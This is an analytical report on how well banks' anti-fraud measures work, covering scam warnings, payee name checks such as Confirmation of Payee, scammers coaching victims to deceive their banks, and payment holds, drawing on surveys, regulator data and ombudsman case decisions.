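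Surveys on whether people read warnings are much weaker evidence. Finextra's *Banks’ scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports a poll of 2,000 UK adults by the fraud-detection company Tunic Pay, in which 33% said they read their bank's warnings before paying. Tunic Pay concludes that payment friction isn't working, but it sells banks an alternative. The poll covered warnings in general, including routine ones that people have little reason to read. Three-quarters of the respondents also doubted that delaying payments for up to 72 hours was effective. NAB, which was promoting its new alerts, surveyed 2,000 Australians and found that 40% were "extremely willing" to accept slower payments for better protection. Each company's results suited its product, and both surveys relied on what people said, so neither shows what victims do when an alert appears.

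### What a good field trial would need

To test an alert experimentally, a bank would first have to choose at random which customers see it. It should randomize by customer rather than by payment, because otherwise someone who sees an alert and tries again might not see one the second time. Withholding a warning from a likely victim is hard to defend, so the bank could test a new alert against its current one. It could also compare payments with risk scores just above the alert threshold to those just below it, since both carry almost the same risk. This comparison would measure the effect only on borderline payments, not on the most suspicious ones.

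Letters would be easier to test. When staff can send only a limited number each week, they can randomize the order and use the people still waiting as the comparison group. About 340 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 62% to 72% in the share who stop, by the same standard formula as for the payment screens. Sunbird sent more first letters than that in 2015 alone. Some people at the back of the queue would lose more money while they waited, but that happens however the queue is ordered.

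The trial should measure money lost to scams over several months rather than payments abandoned in one session. It should follow customers across transfers, cards and cryptocurrency purchases, and ideally across banks. Investment and romance scams need the longest follow-up.

The researchers would also have to find out which payments were scams, but many victims never report them. In Australia in 2021, only 13% of victims reported their loss to Scamwatch, the national reporting service, and about a third told nobody, according to the Australian Banking Association's *ACCC Report* (2022). Sunbird used transfer data to identify 795 new suspected victims in a year, about eight times the number who reported a relationship scam to the state. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) also found that formal reporting was extremely rare. It recommends randomised experiments on cooling-off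 periods, prompts and warnings.

Under-reporting can also make a successful alert appear to increase fraud, because the alert may teach more victims to recognise what happened to them and report it. To guard against this, the bank could contact a random sample from both groups a few weeks later and ask what became of the payment. It could also check whether any of the receiving accounts had since turned out to be mule accounts, which doesn't depend on victims reporting the fraud.

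The trial also has to be larger when some scams go unreported. Suppose 1 in 200 of the payments that trigger the current alert is a scam that goes through, and a new alert would cut that share by 20%. If the bank learns of every scam, the trial needs about 70,000 payments in each group. That rises to about 210,000 if the bank learns of a third of them, and about 540,000 if it learns of only 13%. At NAB's rate of almost a million alerts in six months, the smallest of these trials would take about a month and the largest six or seven.

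## Checking the payee's name

With a payee name check, a bank can tell the customer whether the account belongs to the person or company they named, while an alert can only suggest that the payment resembles a scam. The UK's largest banks introduced the check in 2020 as Confirmation of Payee. Australian banks began rolling out their version in July 2025, and the EU's Verification of Payee followed in October. The check clearly prevents honest mistakes. There is less evidence that it prevents scams, and the strongest evidence is for fake invoices.

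### From the typed name to the result

The check happens before the payment, usually when a customer adds or edits a payee. In the UK, the customer types a name, a sort code (which identifies the bank) and an account number. They also say whether the account is personal or business, according to Nationwide's *Confirmation of Payee explained*. The sending provider passes these details to the receiving provider, which compares the typed name with the account holder's name in its records. There are four possible results.

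| Result | What it means | What the payer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The typed name is the account holder's name | Confirmation that the details match |
| Close match | The names differ slightly | The real account name, so that the payer can compare and correct it |
| No match | The names are different | A warning, with advice to contact the payee |
| Unavailable | The receiving provider doesn't offer the check, didn't reply in time or couldn't check this account | A message that the bank couldn't check the name |

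The bank shows the payer the account holder's real name only if the name entered is a close match. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) sets out the same rule for the EU scheme. If banks always revealed the name, anyone could find out who owned an account by typing in its number. The payer can usually go ahead whatever the result, although HSBC blocks the payment if the account doesn't exist.

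Small differences in names cause many false alarms. According to banking.vision's *Verification of Payee*, EU providers usually accept a first name and surname in reverse order as a match, and treat initials or a surname alone as at least a close match. Tradespeople are harder to match because their accounts are often in the owner's name. UK Finance warns that an account name may differ from a trading name, so a customer who enters a legitimate plumber's trading name may get "no match".

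### An invoice, a safe account and an investment

Tom, another invented customer, is buying a flat and owes his solicitor, Hartley Law, a deposit of £30,000. A criminal who has broken into the firm's email sends him the firm's invoice with the account number changed. Tom types "Hartley Law" and selects a business account. The number belongs to a personal account in the name of J. Price, so the result is "no match".

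The check can catch this scam because Tom knows who he means to pay, and the criminal can't change that name without making him suspicious. Tom can also resolve any doubt by ringing the solicitor on a number he already has. Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check* (2023), a report by the consultancy with the Austrian and German central banks and the Euro Banking Association, also predicts that the check will help when the victim knows the payee but has the criminal's account number. It predicts that more victims will ignore a mismatch when the scammer can keep pressuring them during the payment.

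The result Carol sees depends on the name Daniel tells her to type. If he says the safe account at her bank is in her own name, she types her name, the student's bank returns "no match" and Daniel has to explain it away. In the original story, he gave her the student's real name, so she got a match. He could also have used a mule account at a provider that doesn't answer name checks, in which case she would have seen "unavailable". Daniel has these options because banks don't have safe accounts, so Carol doesn't know what name to expect on one.

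In another invented example, Anil sees an advert for bonds from Crestfield Income Ltd. The criminals behind the advert have registered a company with that name and opened a business account for it. Anil types the name, gets a match and sends £15,000. The check has worked, because the money goes to the company he meant to pay, but the company is a fraud. The match may even reassure him. If the criminals had posed as a genuine investment firm, the check would have had a better chance of exposing them, because their account would probably have been in another name.

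To protect Anil, someone would have to check the company itself. UK Finance says a list of registered investment firms is helping to reduce investment scams, but losses to these scams rose by 40% in 2025.

### What the UK figures measure

In the best-known UK result, claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59% since Confirmation of Payee began, according to Pay.UK's figures in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026). Pay.UK, which runs both the check and the Faster Payments system, measures these claims as a share of all Faster Payments, so growth in the number of payments doesn't distort the result.

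But this figure measures misdirected payments, not scams. The claims come from people who sent money to the wrong account by mistake, for example by mistyping a digit or choosing the wrong contact. When the check catches such a mistake, the payer has every reason to correct it, and no scammer is urging them to continue.

Pay.UK also reports a 20–40% fall in customers' losses to "some types of fraud", citing UK Finance's 2025 report. The range probably comes from UK Finance's totals, which show that losses fell between 2020 and 2024 by 25% for police and bank impersonation, 33% for other impersonation and 37% for invoice scams. If so, it also includes the effect of everything else that banks, police and customers did in those four years.

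The timing of the changes is more informative. Six banking groups had to introduce the check before the others, and they handled about 90% of Faster Payments, so any large effect should have appeared early.

| UK losses (£ million) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 68.8 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 41.3 | −40% |
| Police or bank impersonation | 90.9 | 137.3 | 109.8 | 55.5 | −39% |
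| Other impersonation | 55.8 | 77.5 | 67.8 | 36.9 | −34% |
| CEO fraud | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 5.6 | +17% |
| Purchase, investment, romance and advance fee | 200.5 | 298.8 | 244.6 | 437.2 | +118% |
| All APP scams | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 576.4 | +37% |

Invoice losses fell by 18% in 2021, the first full year of the check, while losses to all other APP scams rose by 50%, as we would expect if the check stopped payments like Tom's. Police and bank impersonation losses rose by 51% in the same year, so the check can't have been a strong defence against scams like Carol's. The later fall in those losses probably has other causes. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the pandemic was changing how people worked, shopped and paid.

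The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the regulator's 2021 data, which Strategy& summarises. In the first quarter after the check began, losses to the relevant types of scam fell by more than 10% at banks that had introduced it and rose by more than 60% at banks that hadn't. Some of the fraud had probably just moved to the banks without the check. If the banks with the check had started with £90 million of this fraud and the others with £10 million, roughly in line with their shares of payments, a 10% fall and a 60% rise would have left £81 million and £16 million, a drop of only 3% in total losses.

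Scammers could avoid the check by opening mule accounts at providers that didn't offer it, so that victims saw "unavailable" instead of "no match". The Payment Systems Regulator did find more fraud arriving at those providers, and its claims for the check became more cautious. In February 2022, its policy statement *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) credited the check with having "curtailed the increase" in APP scams. By May, its consultation paper, also titled *Confirmation of Payee* (2022), reported only "some evidence" that the check had helped curtail the increase in some types of APP scam.

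The Payment Systems Regulator then gave one group of providers until October 2023 to introduce the check and the rest until October 2024. More than 99% of the providers that send Faster Payments now offer it. The staggered deadlines made it possible to compare losses at providers that started a year apart. The regulator's May 2022 paper proposed that each provider report its customers' losses for the year before it introduced the check and for every year after. But the final rules don't require regular reporting, and the 2026 paper doesn't compare the two groups' losses. In late 2025 the regulator called the check "a significant success story in preventing fraud", citing the number of providers and daily checks but no losses by scam type. It has commissioned an independent evaluation of its APP fraud policies.

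Criminals can also avoid the UK check by asking victims to send money abroad, because it covers only Faster Payments and CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system. International payments in APP cases more than doubled in 2025, from 5,983 to 12,312, and their value rose from £49.9 million to £69.6 million. The rise may reflect criminals switching from domestic payments, but the growth in investment scams could also explain some of it.

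### Where the 81% and 15–20% claims come from

Companies that sell or advise on name checks often say that the Dutch version, which the payments firm SurePay launched in 2017, cut fraud by 81%, but they disagree on which kind of fraud. RedCompass Labs' *What is Confirmation of Payee?* says Dutch banks reported an 81% fall in invoice fraud. Signicat, which offers SurePay's product to its customers, describes an 81% reduction in "bank and identity fraud". Strategy& says the number of fraudulent domestic transfers fell by 81%, citing a 2022 parliamentary question to the European Commission.

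A parliamentary question is a politician's request for an answer, not a study. No public data behind the 81% figure can be found, so it is unclear which banks, years or scams it covers. The same question mentions a "massive increase" in fraudulent transfers to accounts elsewhere in Europe, which the companies' versions either omit or mention separately. If much of the fraud moved to those accounts, total losses fell by far less than 81%.

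The evidence better supports a reduction in fraud of unknown size. A Dutch bank interviewed for the Strategy& report said domestic invoice fraud fell significantly after it introduced the check, and that fraud shifted towards cross-border payments. Another interviewee, Edwin Sanders of Rabobank, doubted that such measures reduce total fraud and compared them to playing "whack-a-mole".

The UK claim is easier to test. *IBAN-Name Check* (2025), an article by the financial-services consultancy Projective Group, says that the check cut APP fraud by 15–20% at participating banks in its first year and saved more than £100 million between 2021 and 2022. It attributes these figures to UK Finance but doesn't name a document. UK Finance's own totals show that APP fraud rose 39% in 2021.

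The claimed numbers resemble the fall in total APP losses a year later, from £583.2 million in 2021 to £485.2 million in 2022, and the claim may have begun there. But £58 million of that £98 million (17%) fall came from investment scams, where a name check often finds a match, so the fall can't be treated as the effect of the check.

### Early results from the EU and Australia

Payment providers joined the EU scheme unusually quickly, and more than 2,700 had joined by the time the European Payments Council published *2025* (2026). The scheme also covers euro payments between countries, which makes it harder for criminals to avoid a national check by using an account in another country, as they seem to have done in the Netherlands.

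The first results mainly show how often names match. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that in France, 80% of about 180 million checks in the first month produced a match or partial match, and about 36 million didn't. French banks had feared that worried customers would abandon their transfers, but the volume of transfers barely changed. Most customers whose checks didn't produce a match presumably corrected the name or paid anyway.

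Some of the early problems were technical. Swan, a payments company, found that nearly 19% of its requests to Italian banks failed at first. But matching can improve quickly. At LUXHUB, which runs a platform for banks in Luxembourg, more than 90% of checks have produced a match or close match since December 2025, after banks supplied better data and engineers adjusted the matching rules. Better matching matters for preventing fraud as well as for convenience, because frequent mismatches can lead customers to ignore future ones, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee*. Banks face the same habituation problem with alerts.

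Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports a February 2026 survey in which 68% of Latvians had noticed a name check, and half of those said it had helped to prevent an incorrect transfer. That would be about a third of the population, far more than scammers could plausibly have targeted in five months, so most of the answers must concern mistakes or harmless differences in names.

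Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit many payments in one file. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* reports an opt-out rate of 76% to 84% for ordinary transfers in such files from October 2025 to January 2026. This weakens the check where it should be most useful, because fake invoices often target businesses. In the UK, business accounts bore 68% of invoice scam losses in 2025.

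Even a file of payments that goes through the check may get little protection. *Verification of Payee (VoP)*, from the payments company Convera, explains that the company automatically sends payments from files after a match, a close match or a failed check. A payment to a criminal whose bank doesn't respond to the check would go through without anyone seeing a warning.

None of these early results shows whether scam losses fell. Irish payment fraud rose 27% in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland, but the check was in force for less than three months of that year. It is too early to tell whether GBIC (2023), which represents Germany's banking associations, was right when it predicted before the launch that compulsory name matching would do little to prevent fraud.

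Australia's results are just as incomplete. The Australian Banking Association reports how many payments one bank's customers abandoned after a mismatch, but not how many they made anyway.

The best available figure on that point comes from the British regulator's data in the Strategy& report, where more than 25% of the relevant scam attempts succeeded despite a "no match" result. Projective Group says that most UK payers stop after a mismatch, but gives no percentage and doesn't separate scams from typing errors. The regulator's figure isn't broken down by type of scam, so it probably combines people like Tom, who had no one pressing them to continue, with people like Carol, who had a scammer on the phone.

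### What an ignored mismatch is still good for

When a customer pays despite a mismatch, the sending provider can still count the mismatch in its risk score. The UK regulator says payments with a mismatch are 25 times more likely to be fraudulent, but its source is an article by Form3, a company that sells payment technology. Even if the figure is right, a mismatch is weak evidence by itself. If 1 payment in 10,000 is a scam, 25 times that risk is 1 in 400, so a provider that blocked every payment with a mismatch would stop 399 genuine payments for each scam.

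A mismatch is more useful when the bank has other reasons to suspect fraud. Suppose Carol has typed her own name and the student's bank has returned "no match". Her bank already puts the risk of fraud at 1 in 200 because the payee is new, the amount is large and she is on a long call. If the mismatch multiplies the odds of fraud by 25 and is independent of the other signs, the risk rises to about 1 in 9. That could justify holding the payment, whatever Daniel has told her about the name.

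Finextra's *Rabobank and SurePay introduce Fraud Risk Indicator*, a company announcement, describes extra risk data that accompany each name check and help the bank detect fraud with fewer false alarms. Such data could expose a suspicious account even when the name matches, as it did for Anil.

The receiving provider also sees each request before any money arrives. If three people try to pay the student's account in one afternoon, typing the names of a solicitor, a tax office and a woman of 61, the student's bank has good reason to look at the account. Projective Group suggests that banks use such repeated mismatches to find and isolate suspicious accounts, though it gives no results from a bank that has done so. Even if a persuasive scammer, human or AI, talks Carol out of her doubts about a mismatch, it stays in both banks' records. But the scammer can avoid creating a mismatch by giving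 every victim the account's real name.

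## How scammers coach victims past their bank

Many people who pay a scammer despite a warning had doubts, and some of them told the scammer about them. Interviews, surveys and ombudsmen's case files show that scammers respond by answering the doubts, preparing the victim for the bank's questions and supplying a reason to hide the truth from the bank. This evidence helps explain how warnings fail, but it is little use for estimating how often they fail, because most of it comes from people who lost money.

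### Doubts that the scammer answers

*The Psychology of Scams*, a report by the UK consumer group Which?, contains the most detailed interviews. A research agency recruited 20 people who had each lost at least £500 by bank transfer, five each from impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams, and interviewed them for 90 minutes in July and August 2022. Which? was campaigning for banks to refund more victims, so it had an interest in showing that victims couldn't have protected themselves.

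Several victims had tried to check whether the person they were dealing with was genuine. Ruth, 54, asked a caller who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department how she could know that he wasn't a fraudster. He reassured her by listing her recent transactions, and she lost £9,000. Aliyah, 19, looked up her branch's phone number at a caller's suggestion and found that it matched the one on her screen, which he had faked. Kevin, 59, tested an online girlfriend on obscure 1980s bands. When he asked whether she was genuine, she said he was making her cry, and he felt guilty. Mark, 41, spent months checking a seller's reviewers, photographs and street address before he paid £550 for a tablet that never arrived.

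All four made checks, but relied on evidence that the scammer had supplied or could fake. A caller can have a list of Ruth's transactions without working for her bank. An independent check would have served her better. For example, Nationwide (2026) has added an app feature that shows customers whether they are really on a call with the building society.

Urgency worked partly because it left no time for such a check. Oliver, 44, was rushing to a meeting when a supposed tax official told him he could go to prison, and he paid £600 to end the call. Sarah, 56, paid for a scarce games console after the seller said ten other people wanted it. Many of the 20 were also tired or worried before the scammer made contact. Susan, 64, was caring for her sick father when she got a message, apparently from her daughter, asking for about £2,200. She wondered what it was for but felt she couldn't look into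 it just then.

But some victims are calm when they pay. Ruth said she felt calm partly because the scammer claimed to have booked her an appointment at her branch on Monday. She could save any remaining doubts for that meeting, but the money would be gone by then. Extra time helps only if the victim uses it to talk to someone other than the scammer. Lyla, 41, had a week or two to think about an investment that her sister seemed to be recommending by text. She kept meaning to ring her sister but was working 12-hour shifts and forgot.

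Scammers also try to prevent that conversation. Aliyah's caller got her to send her sister out of the room. Remi, 30, kept an investment offer to himself because the scammer told him only ten people could have it. Katie, 52, lost £4,000 to a man she had met online, and the relationship ended only when her brother found out and messaged him.

### How many victims had doubts

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, reports in *Why scams still succeed* (2026) that 30% of scam victims suspected something was wrong at first but went ahead anyway. Its behavioural scientists surveyed 3,157 Australians in January 2026. They also ran an experiment in which participants judged whether mock investment adverts were scams, and were right 62% of the time.

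The 30% comes from victims' memories, and people who have since learned that they were scammed may remember more suspicion than they felt. The figure also doesn't measure how many people ignored a bank's warning, because the doubts could have arisen at any point in the scam. CommBank doesn't say how many of the 3,157 were victims. Among victims over 65, the share was 22%, according to CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals*.

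If the figure is roughly right, about three in ten victims already suspect something and may mainly need an easy way out, such as the cancel button that worked well in the British app experiment. The other seven don't yet suspect anything, so a warning has to make them suspicious as well as give them a way out.

In the survey, 87% of victims made no independent check before they realised it was a scam. Many thought a check was unnecessary or didn't know how to make one. CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026), which adds a second study from April, gives similar reasons why some victims never spoke to anyone. Of these victims, 34% were embarrassed, 33% thought talking to someone was unnecessary and 31% believed they could handle the situation themselves.

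Victims may also go ahead because they expect their bank to refund them. Flack, McKee and Totman (2025), in *Susceptibility to Fraud/Scams Research*, interviewed 15 recent UK fraud victims. One of them, Gemma, had been scammed the year before. When a caller suggested moving her money to a more secure account, she wondered whether this was another scam. She went ahead because her bank had refunded her the last time, but this time it refused.

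### Warnings that seem to be meant for someone else

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, asked 17 young victims of online fraud in China about the warnings on their payment app. Nine remembered seeing one. Six skipped it, four explained it away and two asked the scammer about it (some did more than one). Several had understood the warning but took it for a general notice that didn't apply to them, or for a fault in the app.

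The researchers think victims' beliefs can lead them to disregard warnings. Someone who is sure she has found a part-time job isn't looking for information about fraud, so a fraud warning seems meant for other people. This effect may grow stronger once money is at stake. Some victims who had paid a large amount said they had to believe the scammer even though they suspected he was lying, because otherwise they would have had to accept the loss.

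Which? offers a similar explanation, cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. A victim who trusts the scammer can relieve that discomfort by dismissing the warning. The interviews fit this theory but don't test it, and Ruth's case can be explained more simply. She asked a sensible question, and the only person she asked gave her a convincing answer.

### What coaching involves

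Besides answering victims' doubts, scammers guide them through the payment process. Ruth's caller knew which screens would appear in her app, including the fraud warning, and told her what to do at each. Aliyah's caller said he would remove the warning before her next payment. It disappeared, as it normally would on a repeat payment to the same person, so he seemed to control her account. Bella, 29, lost £7,750 after a scammer advised her not to mention cryptocurrency in the payment reference. He said this would get round foreign regulations, so she thought he was looking after her interests.

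*Would I lie to you?*, published by the Australian bank ANZ in August 2026, warns of a "troubling" rise in coaching. ANZ sees it mainly in fake investments, where scammers build trust over days or weeks and then give victims cover stories for the bank's questions. Scammers may also say that the bank doesn't want its customers to make money from cryptocurrency, so that its questions look self-interested. Some customers come into branches wearing headphones or with a phone in a pocket, while the scammer tells them what to say to staff. ANZ doesn't say how many customers are coached or how much coaching has increased.

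Scammers who pose as police or bank staff may also claim that the victim's bank is involved in the fraud, according to Lloyds Bank's *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer*. This story is particularly effective because it turns the bank's employees into suspects, so the victim can lie to them and feel that he is doing the right thing.

### Three customers and their banks

A man over 80 believed such a story in July 2024, according to *DRN-5892698*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. Someone who claimed to be investigating fraud inside the Co-operative Bank asked the man, called Mr A in the decision, to help trap the culprit by making two payments, of £9,633 and £2,380, and promised he would get the money back.

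The bank held both payments and spoke to Mr A four times. Each time he said he was paying his builder, and he could describe the work, how he had found the builder and why there were two payments. In every call, staff asked whether anyone had coached him or told him to lie, and said that if so, it was fraud and he should call the police. He said no while the scammer listened on the line. When an employee asked about the invoice, the call dropped, probably because the scammer had ended it. Mr A rang back with a persuasive answer.

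The bank's question was very direct, but Mr A thought he was working for the bank's own investigators and had to keep their secret. He later argued that the bank should have noticed a long pause while he waited for instructions. The ombudsman listened to the recordings and found that the pause lasted about two seconds.

Mrs B's case is even more discouraging, because she recognised her own situation in the bank's warning. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6332340* (2026), she and her husband had found a fake trading platform through social media. In September 2024 they tried to send £19,999 from Santander to an account in their own name at another provider, from which it would go to the scammers. When the bank rang, Mrs B said the money was for savings. The employee described a common fraud in which a supposed broker has customers move money through their own accounts to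 buy cryptocurrency, and she replied that she was too scared to invest in cryptocurrency.

Afterwards she wrote to the scammers that the employee had "pretty much summarised our situation with you guys!" A week later she and her husband tried to send another £11,000. She told the bank it was for foreign currency, then said it might go towards a second home abroad. The employee described the same kind of fraud again, and she still denied that it applied to her.

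Her message is better evidence than most interviews because she wrote it at the time, without hindsight. It shows that she noticed and understood the warning, saw how well it fitted her situation, and asked the scammers for reassurance.

The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank missed signs of scam* (2025) describes how a woman in New Zealand, identified as Jayne, sent NZ$10,000 in June 2021 to someone she had met online. Two weeks later she tried to send another NZ$30,000. Her bank stopped the payment and called her to check the recipient's name and address. Her answers didn't match the details she had given earlier, but the bank let the payment go through. She sent a further NZ$60,000, and over several calls in July she described the recipient as her partner, her business partner and her cousin.

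Months later, the bank's fraud department told Jayne it believed she was being scammed. She didn't accept this and insisted on paying. The bank refused and cancelled her access to international payments, so she sent another NZ$15,000 through a money transfer agency. The ombudsman found that the bank should have been suspicious in June, but thought an earlier warning probably wouldn't have worked because she disregarded the later one. Jayne accepted NZ$5,000 in compensation.

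### What the banks could have noticed

Coached customers can contradict themselves even when they deny everything. Jayne changed her account of the recipient, and Mrs B changed hers of what the money was for. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5777407*, a Bank of Scotland customer admitted in 2022 that he was buying cryptocurrency but denied that anyone was helping him, although the bank had detected software on his computer that lets another person control it remotely. Staff warned him about the software in two calls, but he went ahead.

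None of these signs proves fraud. People also use remote-access software to get help with a printer, and an honest customer may misremember an address. But comparing a customer's answers with the bank's records can expose a lie, whereas asking "Is anyone helping you?" relies on the customer to tell the truth. This approach would have had a good chance of working with Jayne but little chance with Mr A, whose story about the builder was consistent and detailed.

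When a bank refuses a payment, the victim may simply send the money another way. Scoop's *Banking Ombudsman Receiving 40 Cases A Month About Fraud Or Scams* describes Vern, an older New Zealander with an online girlfriend in Asia. His bank warned him twice before he sent NZ$20,000. It then blocked a payment of NZ$26,000, so he moved that money to another bank and sent it from there. He later sent the scammer NZ$14,000 through someone else's account and borrowed NZ$11,000 on his credit card for her. His family had complained to the police and his son had rung the bank. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5092834*, a bank restricted a customer's cryptocurrency payment and sent her to a branch for more checks, but she got round the restriction by using another provider.

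### Whether another warning would have worked

An ombudsman deciding who should bear a loss often has to judge what the victim would have done if the bank had acted differently. In the cases of Mr A, Mrs B and Jayne, an ombudsman concluded each time that more intervention would probably have failed. These are reasonable judgements about individuals, but they're weak evidence of how well warnings work in general.

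Jayne's case shows why. By the time her bank gave its firm warning, she had sent about NZ$100,000 and drained the savings she shared with her husband. To believe the bank, she had to accept that the money was gone and the friendship was false. In June she had sent only NZ$10,000, so believing a warning would have meant accepting a much smaller loss. Her later refusal to believe the bank doesn't tell us much about how she would have responded in June.

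The judgement on Mr A has a similar weakness. The ombudsman doubted that a longer delay would have helped, partly because Mr A had nearly 24 hours to think between the two payments. But by then he had already sent £9,633, and the scammer had told him not to discuss it with anyone. Better evidence for the ombudsman's view is that when the bank delayed at least one payment by 24 hours, Mr A asked it to hurry the payment through.

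Officials can also disagree about the same evidence. An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service thought Santander could have exposed the scam by asking Mr and Mrs B to bring proof of the receiving account to a branch. The ombudsman thought the scammers would have prepared them for the visit. In a separate case, *CS25 Case Study Investment Scams*, the Channel Islands' ombudsman (CIFO) decided that a phone call would probably have stopped a couple who had ignored an online warning before a large payment.

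### How common coaching is

No bank or ombudsman appears to publish the share of scam victims who receive coaching. The nearest figure comes from a survey of 2,000 people that Nationwide commissioned in December 2025. Nationwide says 15% reported fraudsters telling people to lie to their bank, and 31% reported requests to transfer money. If both percentages have the same base, which Nationwide doesn't state, the request to lie was about half as common as the request for a transfer. But the survey covered bank impersonation scams, including failed attempts, and coaching may be more common in long investment scams.

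Ombudsmen's files don't show the rate either. In the UK, customers usually bring a case after their bank has refused a refund, and the bank has a stronger argument for refusing if it has a recording of a clear warning. People who ignored a warning are therefore overrepresented in the files. The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Dispute numbers hit decade high, says Banking Ombudsman* (2026) gives totals and examples, such as a woman who told her bank that a NZ$31,500 withdrawal was for a car, but not the number of victims who lied or were coached.

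A bank could estimate the rate by taking a random sample of confirmed scams in which staff had called the customer, then comparing the call recordings with the victims' messages. The recordings alone wouldn't be enough, because Mr A's coach was on the line for four calls and nobody at the bank noticed.

### People who stopped in time

Interviews with scam victims are biased toward warnings that failed. If a warning stops 900 out of 1,000 people from paying a scammer, a researcher who recruits only people who lost money will interview only people from the other 100.

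*In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) covers the people such interviews miss. In a representative survey of 2,864 Dutch people, 958 described a fraud attempt that had failed. Of the 934 who gave usable answers, 69% said they had recognised the attempt from what they knew about fraud. Only 5.5% mentioned contact with other people, and 2.2% mentioned contact with their bank or card company.

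These results don't show that banks' warnings rarely help, because the largest group had received phishing messages, which people can delete without opening their banking app. The study also had no separate category for people who stopped because of a warning during a payment. Its results mostly describe how people avoid getting drawn into a scam, rather than how they get out of one.

News reports describe a few people who escaped at the last moment. IBTimes UK's *81-Year-Old Outsmarts 'Chase Bank' Scammers After Being Told To Withdraw $9,000* describes a customer who went to her branch to move money to an account that a caller said was for her protection. An employee questioned the transfer, checked the details and found that the account belonged to a stranger. In Moneywise's *This Tampa man nearly lost $15K in a sophisticated ‘cash bag’ scam*, a man stood at the counter with his phone on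 so the scammers could listen, but he felt something was wrong and kept his money. These cases show that live coaching can fail, but two stories are too few to show how often.

A randomised test avoids the bias because it counts everyone who sees the warning. Wen and colleagues ran one for two months on Alipay, the Chinese payment platform. Two of the researchers worked for Alipay's parent company. Among users whose payments looked risky, about 4 million saw the usual notice, which listed several kinds of fraud. Another 43,015 saw a warning that their current transaction was very likely to be fraudulent, and 153,470 saw a warning that they might be the target of a scam, with a description of a specific trick and instructions for verifying the order.

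| Warning | Fraud cases per 10,000 warnings | Genuine payments completed per 10,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual notice | 24 | 9,458 |
| "This transaction" warning | 13 | 9,036 |
| Specific trick and what to do | 17 | 9,086 |

The new warnings cut fraud by 46% and 29%. (The paper gives larger reductions, which don't match its own rates. It also omits the unit for those rates, but its significance tests make sense only if they are percentages.) The more effective warning also stopped about 38 genuine payments for each fraud case it prevented. Some of the frauds may have gone ahead by another route, and the test changed too many things at once to show which part of the wording mattered.

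Still, it suggests that nearly half of the victims who would have paid after the usual notice didn't pay after a more direct one. So someone who ignores one warning won't necessarily ignore the next, at least if they have less invested in the scam than Jayne or Mrs B.

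## Delaying payments, freezing accounts and calling the customer

A bank that fails to change a customer's mind at the payment screen can still hold the payment. UK banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for longer since October 2024, and police in Singapore can block a victim's bank accounts for up to 180 days. Some banks also employ specialists to talk victims out of a scam. There is little evidence of how much money the longer holds, account blocks or specialists have saved.

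### Why a delay might help

A delay could give the victim time to calm down, a relative or friend time to hear about the payment, or the bank time to investigate.

Whether victims calm down during a delay depends most on whether the scammer can still reach them. If Carol's bank held her £9,000 overnight and Daniel left her alone, she might start to wonder why a fraud team had been in such a hurry. But he would probably ring again the next morning to say that criminals were still in her account. Mr A, who thought he was helping to catch a corrupt bank employee, responded to a 24-hour delay by asking the bank to hurry. Other victims, including many investors, are calm from the start.

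A relative can help even while the scammer is still in touch with the victim, but only if they know about the scam, which is why scammers insist on secrecy. A bank or the police could contact the family themselves. Singapore's law requires police to consider how much time relatives and charities need to help the victim. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance lists the police, the receiving provider and open banking payment firms as the third parties a bank might contact, but doesn't mention relatives.

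The bank's investigation depends least on the victim. While the money is on hold, the receiving provider can examine the student's account, and other victims may report it. Suppose three other people have paid into that account, and each has a 10% chance of reporting the fraud within a day and 30% within four days. The chance that at least one of them has reported it rises from 27% after one day to 66% after four, regardless of what Daniel says to Carol.

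### What UK banks can do

A UK bank must normally get a payment to the receiving provider by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) allow up to three more business days if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the payment through fraud or dishonesty. The extra time applies only to sterling payments within the UK.

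Suppose Carol makes her payment on a Thursday. Her bank has until the end of Friday to establish its grounds for suspicion and to tell her about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from her. It can then hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday. The limit is set in business days, so a hold that spans a weekend can last six days, although the government describes the extra time as 72 hours.

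The bank can use the delay only to contact Carol or a relevant third party and decide whether to make the payment. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), if it decides to pay, it must do so immediately rather than wait for the deadline. The guidance also says that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. A new payee and a large amount would give Carol's bank a reason to look further, but the bank needs some factual basis for suspecting fraud before it can delay the payment.

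Banks have a duty to give reasons, and the regulator expects them to tell customers enough to understand the risk, including the grounds for suspicion, unless that would be unlawful. An honest customer needs this information to clear up a mistake, but if Carol repeats it to Daniel, he can use the time until Wednesday to prepare her answers.

The regulations also didn't change the conditions under which a bank can refuse a payment, so a bank that is still suspicious when the hold ends has to refuse under the existing rules or let the money go. Some firms warned the regulator that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another provider, as Vern did in New Zealand. These firms wanted to use the delay to dissuade the customer as well as to investigate, and the final guidance confirms that the regulations don't prevent this. That use fits the government's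 original purpose, since the minister responsible said in a statement quoted by EMM Legal that the law would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent".

### How often UK banks use the power

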